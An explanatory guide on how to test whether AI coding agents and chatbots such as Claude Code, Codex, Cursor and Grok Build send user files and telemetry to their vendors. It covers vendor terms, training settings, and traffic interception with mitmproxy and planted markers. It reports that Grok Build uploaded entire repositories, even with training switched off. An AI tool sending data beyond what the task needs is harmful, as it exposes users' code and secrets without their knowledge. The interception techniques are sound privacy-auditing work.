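# Checking whether AI coding tools and chatbots send user data to the companies that make them

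## What an AI assistant must send, and what else can leave the computer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor send data from the user's computer to the companies that make them. Most of them have to, because the language model that writes the answers runs on the company's servers. Users and security researchers often claim that a product also sends files it had no need to open, whole projects, or a record of the user's habits. Anyone can test many of these claims on an ordinary computer by reading the company's terms, recording the application's network traffic, and inspecting its code and the files it keeps on disk. To interpret the results, the tester has to know what normal traffic looks like.

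The vendor is the company that makes and operates the application. The client is the part of the application that runs on the user's computer, which may be a desktop program, an editor extension, a terminal command or a browser page. The client sends the vendor's servers a model request, which contains the user's prompt and its context. For a chatbot, that context is usually the conversation so far and any files the user attached. A coding agent also reads files, runs commands and edits code, so its model requests can include much more of what is on the computer.

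### One coding request, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one request through Codex CLI, the version of OpenAI's coding agent that runs in a terminal. The user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that describes a project.

1. The user types the request. The client places it at the end of a longer list, which holds standing instructions for the model, descriptions of the available tools, any instructions the user keeps in configuration files, and the path of the current folder. In Bolin's example that path includes his account name. The client sends the whole list.
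2. The model has not seen the README yet. It returns a tool call, which is an instruction for the client to do something locally. Here the instruction is to run "cat README.md", a command that prints the file.
3. The client runs the command on the user's computer, adds the output to the list and sends the list again. The text of the README has now left the computer.
4. The second and third steps repeat, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns an ordinary message saying that the work is finished.
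5. The user replies that the diagram lacks a bike shed. The client sends everything once more, README included, with the new sentence at the end.

The user named one file here, but often the user names none and the model picks, so the user can't tell from the prompt alone which files will leave the computer. When asked to fix failing tests, Claude Code might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files and open them, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The client can reach every file in the folder where the user started it, and can run any command the user could. It sends the model only the conversation, the contents of files it has read, the output of commands, and some notes and instructions that it loads at the start.

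Speedscale, a company that sells traffic-recording software, recorded a session of Claude Code version 2.0.75 in late December 2025 and published it as *Peeking Under the Hood with Claude Code*. The prompt asked for suggestions to make a project's code more readable. The requests to the model contained that prompt, a listing of the project folder with file names, sizes and dates, and the results of other tool calls.

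Because the client resends the history with each request, total traffic grows faster than people expect. If each step adds 3 KB of new material, request number *n* contains 3*n* KB, and the first *n* requests total 3*n*(*n* + 1)/2 KB. After 40 steps, the client has collected 120 KB but sent about 2.5 MB, not counting the standing instructions. A large total is therefore weak evidence of a hidden upload, and it is normal for the same file to appear thirty times in a recording.

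Some newer connections avoid resending the whole conversation with each request. Yu and Nathan (2026), in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API*, report that most Codex traffic now uses a lasting connection on which the server keeps the earlier conversation in memory and the client sends only what is new. In InfoQ's comparison, the older method was sending nearly ten times as much data per request by the ninth turn. Anthropic's API still requires the client to send the full history by default, though Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes a trial option under which the server holds the conversation for a short time. The server has the earlier text under either arrangement, so a small request late in a session only means that the client didn't have to send that text again.

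All of this normally travels encrypted. The client and server use TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses, to agree on keys that only they hold. Someone who records the traffic between them can usually see which server the client contacted, when, and roughly how much it sent, but cannot read the content. A tester who wants to see the content therefore needs more than a recording. The vendor's server decrypts the data on arrival, so encryption in transit does not prevent the vendor from reading it.

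### Data that the model does not need

The most common additional data is telemetry, which records how people use the application and how it fails. The client sends it separately from model requests. JetBrains' *Product Data Collection and Usage Notice*, which covers a family of programming editors, lists request counts, error rates, time spent on a project and mouse clicks. As of May 2026, Anthropic's *Data usage* describes Claude Code's telemetry as covering latency, reliability and usage patterns, but not code or file paths.

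Telemetry with no code in it can still be detailed. The events in Speedscale's recording included the length of the messages, the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process), the cost of a request, the user's terminal program, and lasting identifiers for the account and organisation. They went to the logging company Datadog and to an Anthropic address that Speedscale took to be a relay for Statsig, an analytics firm that OpenAI had bought. Anthropic's page from May 2026 mentions neither firm, and names only Anthropic for usage data and Sentry for error reports. Either the set-up changed in the five months between the recording and the page, or the page is less specific than the recording, which is a reason to date every such finding. An unfamiliar address may also belong to the user's employer, since Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains how an employer can have Claude Code export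 usage data to the employer's own systems.

When a Claude Code user runs the feedback command, the client sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years. The short survey that sometimes appears during a session sends only a rating, but a second question may then ask whether Anthropic can look at the transcript. If the user answers "yes", the client uploads the conversation and the raw session log. It first removes recognisable keys and passwords but leaves source code unchanged. A user who answered "yes" weeks ago and forgot could easily mistake that upload for a secret one.

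Claude Code also sends small functional messages that few users would think of. Before its web tool opens a page, the client sends the site's hostname to Anthropic to check it against a blocklist. It does this even for customers who get the model through another company's cloud, and even if they have turned off what Anthropic calls non-essential traffic. A separate setting turns off the check.

Indexing, which lets the model search a large project by meaning, sends far more. The editor Cursor uploads the code in small chunks, and its servers convert each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar passages close together. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the readable code does not remain on the servers after the request, but the embeddings, file names and hashes (short fingerprints of the content) may. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI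 tools, quotes Cursor's explanation that when the user later asks a question, the server finds the closest embeddings and returns the locations of the matching passages, which the client then reads from disk and uploads again. The stored embeddings may also reveal the code. Willison was reminded of a research paper titled *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*.

Some applications take snapshots of a project in the background, which may stay on the user's computer or be uploaded. Claude Code copies a file before editing it so that the user can undo the change, and it stores those copies and plain-text logs of each session on the user's disk. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI's coding agent, Grok Build, sent snapshots of entire repositories to company storage.

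A repository is a project folder tracked by Git, a program that stores every version of a file the user has committed, meaning saved to the project's history. If a programmer commits a password by mistake and deletes it the next day, the old version containing the password is still in the history. Someone who receives the whole repository therefore gets deleted material as well as the current files. The Hacker News (2026) points to such leftover credentials as one of the dangers of uploading a repository.

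The vendor can then pass data on to other companies. Willison, citing Cursor's own list, names Amazon, Microsoft and Google as hosts, Fireworks as the company running Cursor's own models, turbopuffer as the store for embeddings, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as suppliers of other models. The client doesn't have to contact any of them directly. Even when users pay a model company separately and enter their own access key, each request still goes through Cursor's servers, because Cursor assembles the final prompt there. A recording made on the user's computer therefore doesn't show where the vendor sends the data next.

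### Models that run on the user's own computer

Running the model locally removes the main reason for sending prompts, but it can require powerful hardware. The documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, describes an on-device model that takes a 52.8 GB download and needs 96 GB of graphics memory. Smaller models run on ordinary laptops. Ollama, the company behind a widely used program for running models, writes in its *Privacy Policy* (2026) that it does not see prompts or answers that stay on the user's machine, though it may collect the program's version number and a count of requests. It also offers cloud models, whose prompts go to servers, so using Ollama does not by itself mean that prompts stay on the computer.

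The application around the model needs its own check. VS Code users can chat with a local model, but Cinnamon (2026) notes in *Use your own language model key in VS Code* that the editor also uses small models in the background to write chat titles, commit messages and suggested names. These tasks default to the built-in models of Copilot, GitHub's AI service. A commit message describes a change to the code, so a signed-in user who chose a local model for chat may still be sending code elsewhere when the editor writes one. Users who are not signed in to GitHub don't get those defaults, and can work fully offline by choosing a local model for the background tasks too. VS Code's automatic model selection can also send a request to a cloud model when the local one fails to respond.

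Raycast's help page *Local Models* says "almost nothing" reaches the company when its desktop assistant uses a local model. The exceptions are tools that run on Raycast's servers, such as image generation, and the chat history of users who have turned on cloud sync. Disconnecting the network is a quick way to test whether the model is local, but it doesn't show what the assistant sends once the connection is back.

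### From access to training

The complaint "it sends my data" can refer to any of seven events:

1. The application can read a file.
2. It reads the file.
3. It transmits the contents.
4. The server accepts them.
5. The vendor stores them.
6. Someone on the vendor's staff looks at them.
7. The vendor trains a model on them.

Each of these steps needs its own evidence. People often skip some in their reasoning, usually going from the first to the third or from the third to the seventh.

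A program's code is mostly evidence of what the program can send. Codex CLI is open source, so anyone can read its code as the programmers wrote it. Many other clients come as compiled programs, including Claude Code, which Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes as a native binary. A compiler translates source code into instructions for the processor and discards the comments and many of the names, although text such as server addresses tends to survive. An analyst can recover a good deal from a compiled program, but the work is slow and involves some guesswork. Even when the code is readable, finding an upload function in it doesn't establish that the function ever runs. That may depend on a remote setting, a value the client fetches from the vendor's server, which lets the vendor change the program's behaviour without an update. Grok Build's uploads stopped in this way in July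 2026, with the same version of the program still installed.

An AI coding tool can read a file without sending its contents. A search command may go through ten thousand files and print three matching lines, and only those three lines enter the next model request. A log showing that the agent opened a file is therefore weaker evidence that the file was sent than a recording of outgoing traffic that contains the file's text.

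The server's reply is evidence for the fourth event. Web servers answer each request with a status code, and 200 means success. The audit quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* recorded that code for Grok Build's uploads, which is good evidence that the server accepted them. The recording would look the same whether the server deleted the data a second later or kept it for years.

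Storage, staff access and training are also separate from one another, and the user cannot observe any of them. Anthropic, for example, keeps transcripts that users share after a survey for up to six months but says it does not train on them. If a model reproduces a passage of someone's code, that does not prove that the application on their computer sent it, because the model may have learned the passage from a public copy.

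## Stating the claim precisely and reading the vendor's terms

"Claude Code sends my passwords to Anthropic" is a typical complaint, and nobody can test it as it stands. It might mean that the program searches the disk for passwords when it starts. It might also mean that the user pasted a password into a prompt and the client sent the prompt, as it has to. To make the complaint testable, the tester fills in six details:

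1. The data: the contents of a file named .env, where programmers often keep passwords and access keys. The tester writes a unique fake password into it. This is a planted marker, and if it turns up in the traffic, it must have come from that file.
2. The trigger: the user asks the agent to correct the spelling in README.md, which gives it no reason to open .env.
3. The destination: any address that Anthropic operates. An employer's own logging server wouldn't count.
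4. The account type: a personal Pro subscription.
5. The settings: model training off, everything else as installed.
6. The version: 2.1.126, with the operating system and the date, since a remote setting can change what the same version does.

The complaint is now that Claude Code 2.1.126 sends the contents of .env to Anthropic when a Pro user with training switched off asks it to correct the spelling in README.md.

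If the marker appears in the decrypted traffic, the claim holds for that run. If it doesn't, the run counts against the claim, provided the tester could read everything the client sent. To check whether the recording captured everything, the tester can repeat the run and ask the agent to open .env. If the agent opens the file and the marker still doesn't appear, the recording is incomplete.

The model chooses which files to open, so the same prompt can produce different traffic each time. Ten runs in which the client doesn't send the file refute the claim that it always does, but are much weaker evidence that it never does. If it sent the file in one run out of ten on average, there would still be about a 35% chance of not seeing it sent in ten runs. It takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

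The answer can also depend on the account type and version, so testers with different setups can correctly report different results. Claude Code's telemetry is on by default for people who use Anthropic's own service and off by default for those who reach the model through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service. Anthropic notes that since version 2.1.126, it is also on by default for Bedrock users if the platform hosting the program sets a particular variable.

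| Claim | Evidence it needs | Not enough on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The client read a file | A log of file access from the operating system or the agent | Permission to read the file |
| The client sent the file's contents | Decrypted traffic containing the file's text or a planted marker | A connection to the vendor, or a large upload |
| The client is able to upload whole projects | The upload function in its source or compiled code | A broad clause in the privacy policy |
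| The client sends data to another company | The address in a traffic record, and proof of who operates it | An unfamiliar hostname |
| A switch stops the sending | Recordings of the same task with the switch on and off | The name of the switch |
| The server accepted the data | The server's success reply | A request that left the computer |
| The vendor stored the data, or its staff read it | The vendor's records or admission, its answer to a data-access request, or a regulator's finding | The server's success reply |
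| The vendor may train on the data | The terms for that account type, and the position of the training switch | The terms for another account type |
| The vendor did train on the data | The vendor's records or admission | A model that writes similar code |
| The vendor broke a promise | A dated copy of the promise, plus evidence of the act itself | Behaviour that surprised the user |

### Which documents to read

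The privacy policy is the obvious place to start, but it often covers everything a company does and gives little detail about any one product. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had to read six documents to find out how OpenAI used people's chats: the main policy, an addendum on data processing and four help pages.

The next step is to read the terms for the user's type of account. For Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, the terms depend on how the user signs in. Google's *License, Terms of Service, and Privacy Notices* lists different terms for a personal Google account, an unpaid API key, a paid API key, and a key for Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for businesses.

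The product's data-usage page is usually the most helpful document for a tester, because it describes individual data flows and the settings that control them, but the tester may need to read other pages too. Anthropic offers a version of its Claude Desktop application for companies that get the model through another provider's cloud. Anthropic's *Telemetry and egress* states that this version sends conversation content only to the chosen model provider. A companion Anthropic page lists other routes, including web searches, connections to outside services and files that users export. Someone who had read only the first page might report an ordinary web search as a broken promise. The companion page also describes a route that few people would think of. Claude Code in the terminal can resume a coding session begun in the desktop application, and it then sends the earlier conversation to whichever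 provider the terminal uses.

A vendor's list of subprocessors, the other companies that handle data on its behalf, helps identify who might receive data after it reaches the vendor. Summaries in app directories are less dependable. Cursor's entry in Slack's directory links to its subprocessor list and states that with Privacy Mode on "no data is retained", but Cursor's own data-use page says model providers may still store prompts that trigger an abuse detector, in order to investigate them.

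Vendors write network documentation for administrators who maintain firewalls, but testers can also use it to learn which addresses to expect. For example, Anthropic's *Enterprise network configuration* explains that versions of Claude Code before 2.1.116 contact storage.googleapis.com to fetch their installer and updates. A tester who didn't know this might suspect that Claude Code was uploading data to Google's storage service.

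However, an address alone doesn't show what the client sent to it. Claude Code uses api.anthropic.com both for model requests and for checking hostnames against the blocklist. The business version of Claude Desktop uses the same address for updates, usage telemetry and a directory of connectors. The list of required addresses for Claude Code also leaves out its optional telemetry, which Anthropic documents on another page, so an address missing from the list may still be documented elsewhere.

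### Training, retention, telemetry and transmission

Users often switch off one thing and assume they have switched off another. Four kinds of setting are easy to confuse:

- A training setting controls whether the vendor may use the data to improve its models.
- A retention setting controls how long the vendor keeps the data.
- A telemetry setting controls whether the client sends records of use and failures.
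- A transmission setting controls whether the client sends particular content at all.

Claude Code users choose in their online account whether Anthropic can train on their data. Turning training off also shortens retention from five years to 30 days, but the client still sends prompts and files. DISABLE_TELEMETRY turns off usage telemetry and DISABLE_ERROR_REPORTING turns off error reports, but neither changes the training choice. The client also keeps session transcripts on the user's own disk, for 30 days unless the user sets a different period. Changing that period doesn't affect the copy Anthropic holds.

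The business version of Claude Desktop has four switches, all on by default, for crash reports, usage analytics, cosmetic extras such as icons, and automatic updates. Anthropic calls the crash reports "essential telemetry", but an administrator can turn them off and lose only remote support. Anthropic says that with all four switches off, the application makes no connections to Anthropic's hosts while running, but that it still needs downloads.claude.ai at the start of a session unless the customer used the offline installer. A tester should expect to see that connection, as well as conversations going to the model provider. None of this describes the ordinary Claude Desktop application, where people sign in with a Claude account.

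OpenAI's Codex has a separate control for training on "full environments", a term that OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* does not define. Changing the training setting in ChatGPT does not change that control. Codex also sends anonymous usage metrics by default, and OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* gives the configuration file line that turns them off.

Turning off telemetry in Google's Antigravity may also opt a user out of training. TechRadar's *Google is making Gemini CLI users switch to its new Antigravity 2.0* reports that in June 2026 Google stopped serving personal accounts through Gemini CLI and moved them to Antigravity, a newer tool. Four months earlier, an Antigravity user complained in a forum post titled *Urgent* (2026) that the terms promised a way to refuse training on source code and prompts, but the application offered only a switch labelled "Enable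 Telemetry". In *Data privacy for commercial use*, someone answering for Google's team told the user j1251 that turning off telemetry also stops the collection of interaction data. A participant in another thread, *How can I completely opt out of the use of my data*, had heard the same but objected that nothing in the terms of use confirmed it. The objection is fair, because a forum reply is a weaker commitment than a contract.

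Turning off training on user data may not stop a tool from uploading it. Arize's *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?*, a comparison by a company that sells software for monitoring AI, reports that Grok Build kept uploading repositories after "Improve the model" was turned off.

### Terms for personal and business accounts

Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' conversations only if they had explicitly agreed. On 28 August that year it announced new terms for Free, Pro and Max accounts, including Claude Code use through those accounts. Existing users had until 8 October to accept the terms and choose whether to allow training. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Business accounts are exempt, according to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025).

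Sources disagree on whether this counts as training "by default." Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the revised policy permits training unless the user disables the setting. King and colleagues use the same description. Arize says this is not default training because users choose during setup. The policy's wording supports Wheeler, but a tester can avoid the argument by recording whether the setting is on or off. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* allows the company to train safety models on conversations flagged for safety review even when the setting is off.

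GitHub changed its terms for Copilot, and since 24 April 2026 it has trained on data from Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opt out. The data includes prompts, answers, the code around the cursor, file names and the structure of the repository. GitHub had previously stated that it did not train on data from any plan, according to Classmethod's *I checked the settings since interaction data from GitHub Copilot Free/Pro/Pro+* (2026). Users who had already refused data collection for product improvement did not have to opt out again, according to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026).

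GitHub excludes the content of private repositories "at rest" from training, but that phrase is easy to misread. GitHub says that Copilot processes code from a private repository while someone is using it there, and that this code can go into training unless the user opts out. It also says it will not share the data with outside model providers or "other independent service providers". ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* describes a passage in GitHub's FAQ that lets GitHub hire service providers to help with training if they use the data only for GitHub. The two statements are compatible if "independent" means a company that uses the data for its own purposes, but few readers would guess that meaning from the announcement alone.

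| Vendor | Personal accounts | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code | Trains if the user's setting allows it | No training unless the customer agrees to provide data |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT and Codex | May train unless the user opts out | No training unless the organisation opts in |
| GitHub, Copilot | Trains unless the user opts out | Business and Enterprise plans exempt |
| Cursor | May store code and train on it with Privacy Mode off, no training with it on | Privacy Mode decides here too |
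| Google, Antigravity and Gemini CLI | Antigravity's terms allow training unless the user changes a setting, by the account in *Urgent* | Google Cloud terms for Vertex AI and for Code Assist Standard and Enterprise |

An earlier version of Google's *Terms of Service and Privacy Notice* for Gemini CLI said that Google would not train on Vertex AI users' prompts, answers or related code.

OpenAI's opt-out from training has two limits. It applies only to new conversations, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. If a user who has opted out rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation.

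Cursor's Privacy Mode covers training and storage, so the client still uploads code for indexing and for answering requests. To support Privacy Mode, Cursor has zero data retention agreements with model providers, who promise not to store prompts and outputs after answering a request. Users cannot check that promise from their own computers. When Privacy Mode is off, Cursor exempts accounts created before 15 October 2025 from having their prompts shared with model providers, which presumably means sharing beyond what is needed to answer a request.

 

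### How far a policy can be trusted

King and colleagues looked at the consumer chatbots of six American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They collected 28 documents, mostly the versions in force in May 2025, and sorted the contents by hand into categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law. A second team member reviewed each person's work. They concluded that all six companies appear to train on chats by default and that some keep chats indefinitely. Business customers were typically exempt. Only Microsoft described removing identifying details, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training.

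The finding about all six companies is weaker than it sounds. Amazon's written policies did not mention training on chats, so King and colleagues relied on a notice in the chatbot's interface, and their summary table lists Amazon as "Not Specified". They also treated "may use" as "uses" unless a company explicitly ruled the practice out. That is a sensible way to judge risk, but it shows only what the companies have reserved the right to do. The study did not cover coding agents.

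For *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) gathered 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supplementary documents from 11 companies, and identified 3,463 changes to individual sentences. The policies averaged 3,346 words, about 54% more than a 2019 average for general software, and required a university reading level. About 75% of sentences contained a vague word such as "might" or "sometimes" in 2025, compared with 72% for ordinary software in 2021, so AI companies' policies are longer and harder to read but hardly vaguer. Companies often changed their policies when they launched products, and sometimes after pressure from regulators.

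A published policy still has legal force. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can require a company to keep to what it has told consumers. The agency has made three companies delete personal data and the algorithms they trained on that data, but King and colleagues knew of no such action against a large language model developer.

A specific promise also gives the tester something to check. Anthropic promises to keep file paths out of Claude Code's telemetry, so a single recorded telemetry message with a file path in it would contradict that promise. King and colleagues quote a vaguer sentence from Meta's policy, "We keep information as long as we need it to provide our Products". No recording could contradict that sentence, and even someone with access to Meta's servers would struggle to disprove it.

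Omissions in a policy are harder to interpret. A policy may permit the collection of "content" without mentioning that the client packs up a whole repository in the background. Neither the broad permission nor the missing description shows whether the upload happens. Arize lists Grok Build's repository uploads as undisclosed and Cursor's indexing uploads as disclosed. Both tools sent more code than the immediate task needed, but only Cursor's users could have learned of it from the documentation.

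Vendors also revise these pages, sometimes without an announcement. An older version of Anthropic's data-usage page named Statsig as the recipient of Claude Code's telemetry. On 13 March 2026, OpenAI's page on training listed ChatGPT, Sora and Operator as examples of its services for individuals, and a later version lists ChatGPT and Codex. ConductAtlas, a service that archives such documents, holds a copy of Cursor's page dated 3 September 2026 and lists changes to it in June and July. Anyone who tests a promise should save the page on the day of the test, because the vendor may replace it before someone else repeats the test.

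## Recording and decrypting network traffic

Once the tester has a precise claim and dated copies of the vendor's pages, they run the application and record what it sends. Testers usually plant markers in a dummy project, use the application on that project, and search the recorded traffic for the markers. The search is easy, and most of the effort goes into getting a complete, readable recording.

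### What each kind of recording can prove

The simplest recordings involve no decryption. A tester can use the operating system to list which programs have open connections, log the hostnames the computer looks up, and count the bytes it sends.

| Recording | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Connection list | A program contacted a certain numeric address at a certain time | Who was using the address, if a cloud company shares it among customers, and what the program sent |
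| Domain lookups | Something on the computer asked for a certain hostname | Which program asked, and whether it then connected |
| Byte counts | A large upload took place, or none did, if the count covers every program | What the upload contained |
| Full decryption | The text of a particular file left the computer | Traffic that bypassed the recording, and what the server did with the data |

If a hostname is missing from the recorded DNS lookups, that is only weak evidence that the computer didn't contact it, because the computer may have cached the answer from an earlier lookup and some programs encrypt their lookups. The start of a TLS connection is often a better source. The client usually sends the hostname there unencrypted, so that a server hosting several sites can return the right certificate.

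Byte counts are most useful for ruling out large uploads. If all the programs on the computer together sent 200 KB, none of them can have uploaded a 50 MB file of random data. The data has to be random because source code compresses well, so a big project can become a small upload. For this reason, *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026) measured uploads with files that don't compress. But a byte count can't show that a 60-byte password stayed on the computer, because it would fit into any telemetry message.

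Only decryption shows the contents of the traffic. A packet capture, which copies the traffic in its encrypted form, is still worth running at the same time because it can reveal connections that are missing from the decrypted recording.

### How an intercepting proxy decrypts traffic

An intercepting proxy is a program that sits between the client and the server and decrypts, records and forwards their traffic. To decrypt the traffic, it must first pass the client's security checks. A server proves its identity with a certificate signed by an organisation called a certificate authority. The client has a list of authorities it trusts and refuses to connect if anyone else signed the certificate.

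The free proxy mitmproxy creates its own certificate authority the first time it runs, and the tester adds that authority to the client's list. According to mitmproxy's documentation, a request then goes through these steps:

1. The client connects to the proxy and asks it to open a connection to, say, api.example.com.
2. The proxy replies that the connection is open.
3. The client begins the TLS handshake and states the hostname it wants.
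4. The proxy pauses the handshake, connects to the real server itself and reads the server's certificate.
5. The proxy creates a new certificate with the same names on it, signs it with its own authority and gives it to the client.
6. The client checks the certificate, finds a signature it trusts, and sends its request encrypted with keys that it shares with the proxy.
7. The proxy decrypts the request, records it, encrypts it again for the real server and forwards it.

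Each installation of mitmproxy creates a different certificate authority, so other people who use the program can't intercept the tester's traffic. But anyone who copied the tester's private key could, so the tester should remove the authority from the computer after the test.

Programs look for trusted certificates in different places. For *What data do coding agents send, and where to?*, Pye recorded traffic from seven coding agents between July and September 2025, and needed a lot of trial and error to make them accept the test certificate. Zed, Cursor and Copilot used the operating system's list of trusted certificates. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI needed two environment variables, which are settings a program inherits from whatever starts it. Such instructions go out of date. For example, Anthropic now says that Claude Code reads the operating system's list by default, although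 copies installed through npm, a package manager, need a fairly recent version of Node.

Even when the main program accepts the certificate, the commands it runs may reject it. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Behind TLS-Inspecting Proxies* that Codex passes only some environment variables to commands in its sandbox. A package installation inside the sandbox can therefore fail with a certificate error while Codex's own requests go through.

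### Three ways to send traffic through the proxy

The easiest way to send a program's traffic through a recording proxy is to set HTTPS_PROXY, an environment variable that many programs read to find a proxy. mitmproxy's *Proxy Modes* recommends starting with an ordinary proxy setting if the application supports one. However, each part of an application handles the setting in its own way. In the business version of Claude Desktop, the application window, the coding agent and the sandbox for the agent's commands each find their proxy differently. On Linux, no proxy settings reach that sandbox, so its commands connect directly. Anthropic warns administrators that a proxy setting directs traffic to the proxy but does not force it to go there.

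An HTTP proxy setting can also change what the client sends. When Claude Code connects through a gateway (a server that relays its model requests), it may send a small request at startup to warm up the connection. According to Anthropic, it skips that request if it finds an HTTP proxy setting. The difference is harmless here, but a recording made this way isn't always identical to normal traffic.

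A transparent proxy needs no cooperation from the client, because the operating system or a router redirects the traffic. Pye chose this method after finding that some parts of the editors ignored the editors' proxy settings. Pye ran the coding agent, the proxy and domain lookups in three separate sandboxes on one laptop. The agent's sandbox could reach the internet only through the proxy's sandbox, and the laptop's other programs used a separate network. Mitmproxy's local capture mode gives a similar result with less work, by redirecting the traffic of one program or the whole computer. On Linux, this mode misses traffic from containers that have their own network.

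The third way is to give the client a substitute server address. Claude Code, for example, reads its server's address from the variable ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL. If the tester sets this variable to the address of a program on the same computer, the client sends its model requests to that program. The tester doesn't need a test certificate if the connection uses plain HTTP. The program can forward the requests to the real server or send back made-up replies.

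In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) used a substitute address to compare the instructions that five coding agents add to a user's prompt. They tried 1,911 releases and captured the first request to the main model from 1,886. Each release ran in a fresh container with an empty project folder, and the prompt was always "I AM THE USER PROMPT", which made it easy to find in the traffic. The prompt alone didn't identify the main request, because some agents first send it to a helper model that writes a title for the session. The local server had to recognise those requests and answer them with a made-up title.

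This method suits a study of model requests, but it is a poor test for hidden uploads because it captures only the traffic that follows the address setting. For example, Claude Code contacts api.anthropic.com directly to check whether its fast mode is available, so that check never appears in the substitute server's log. The client can also behave differently when the address changes. Schmalbach, a software developer, reports that Claude Code altered its prompt text for certain addresses. To test a claim about everything an application sends, the best of the three methods is a transparent proxy combined with a firewall that blocks every other way out.

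### Running the test

1. Prepare a clean machine that holds no real keys or private files. A virtual machine is convenient, because the tester can save its state and restore it before each run. Cleaning up by hand is less thorough. Pye deleted settings, caches and hidden project files between runs, but left Zed's GitHub sign-in in place because signing in again required a browser that didn't work in the sandbox.
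2. Open a throwaway account of the type that the claim names, and write down its settings.
3. Record the date, the operating system, the application's version and the SHA-256 hash of its program file. Two testers whose files have the same hash have the same program. Automatic updates should be off, or the tester should check the hash again at the end.
4. Create a project of fake files and put a different planted marker in each.
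5. Start the proxy and the packet capture, and confirm that a request from the application appears in both.
6. Record an idle baseline: open the application, sign in, and leave it alone for half an hour.
7. Record a run in which the prompt tells the model to reply "OK" and open no files.
8. Record a normal task, such as correcting the spelling in README.md.
9. Search the request bodies from all three runs for the markers. For every match, note the time, the address, the size of the request and the server's reply.

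A good marker is long, random and made only of letters and digits, such as K7QX2M9TRV4BHW8ZNE3J. A short word might turn up by chance, and the client may change quotation marks or accented letters before sending text. Markers should not appear in prompts, file names or commit messages, because these can reach the server even if the client doesn't send the file.

Long files need a marker at the top and another at the end. Speedscale's *Peeking Under the Hood of Cursor's API Calls* describes recorded traffic in which Cursor sent only the first 4K of each file it selected. A marker placed only below that point would not have appeared in the traffic, even though Cursor had sent part of the file. It also helps to put a marker in a file that Git is set to ignore, and another in a file that the tester commits and then deletes. The second marker will appear if the client sends the project's history.

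If the claim is about secrets, at least one marker should look like a real access key. The fake passwords in cereblab's test did not, so the audit couldn't show whether Grok Build would have removed a key in a recognisable format.

The idle baseline records the update checks and telemetry that occur without any prompt, so that the tester doesn't attribute them to a task. The run in which the model is told not to read files is the most informative of the three, because a marker in that traffic shows that the client sent a file the task didn't need. The tester should still check the model's replies for tool calls, since models sometimes read files despite being told not to. Some clients also load instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md, at the start of every session, so a marker in one of those files will appear regardless of the prompt.

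The recordings will contain the account's access tokens. Anyone who publishes them should remove the tokens first.

### How a recording can miss data

If the application works normally while the proxy's log stays empty, the traffic is going around the proxy. mitmproxy's event log shows a "client connect" message for each connection that arrives, so the tester can check for those first. A partial bypass is harder to notice, because the log still shows requests from the parts of the application that use the proxy. One cause is QUIC, a newer protocol that can carry web traffic over UDP instead of the usual TCP. *Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system that looks for malicious tools in an agent's traffic. Its set-up combined a proxy with a packet capture and blocked UDP on port 443, so that clients such as Claude Desktop could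 not use QUIC to avoid the proxy. A firewall rule that lets only the proxy reach the internet prevents most other bypasses. Any component that ignores the proxy then fails to connect, and its blocked attempts appear in the firewall's log.

An application that uses certificate pinning accepts only the certificates its maker has chosen, so it rejects the proxy's certificate even if the operating system trusts it. The proxy logs a connection followed by a failed handshake, and the application may report a network error or lose a feature without showing any error. A program that looks for trusted certificates somewhere other than where the tester installed the proxy's certificate fails in the same way, so the tester should rule that out before concluding that the application uses pinning. mitmproxy's *About Certificates* describes two options for pinned applications. The tester can modify the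 application to remove the check, but is then no longer testing the program that the vendor shipped. The tester can also let the connection through undecrypted, but can then see only the hostname and the byte count.

Some clients send data in a binary format. Cursor uses Protobuf, which replaces field names with numbers, and Pye's analysis script turned much of its traffic into unprintable characters. Speedscale used a decoder that recovered the structure but not the names, so the prompt appeared in a field labelled "1:LEN". Working out what the other fields mean takes guesswork. Protobuf stores text unchanged, so a search of the raw bytes will still find a marker. However, Pye suspected that Cursor had encoded some of the data a second time, and a plain search would miss a marker in that data.

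Compression hides markers completely, and the sign of it is a large request with almost no readable text. Claude Code can compress its requests with gzip, but Anthropic documents a setting, CLAUDE_CODE_GZIP_REQUEST_BODIES=0, that turns this off for model requests and telemetry. A proxy can often undo compression that the request's headers declare, but it won't unpack an archive inside the request, so the tester has to save and unpack it. One upload that cereblab captured was a Git bundle, a single file containing a repository. Cloning the bundle restored the files, one of which contained the marker.

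Base64, a common way of writing binary data as text, converts three bytes at a time, so the same marker can take three different forms depending on where it starts. Decoding the whole body before searching it is therefore safer than searching for one encoded form. If the client encrypts data before TLS encrypts it again, the proxy records only unreadable bytes, and the tester has to inspect the client for the key or the original data.

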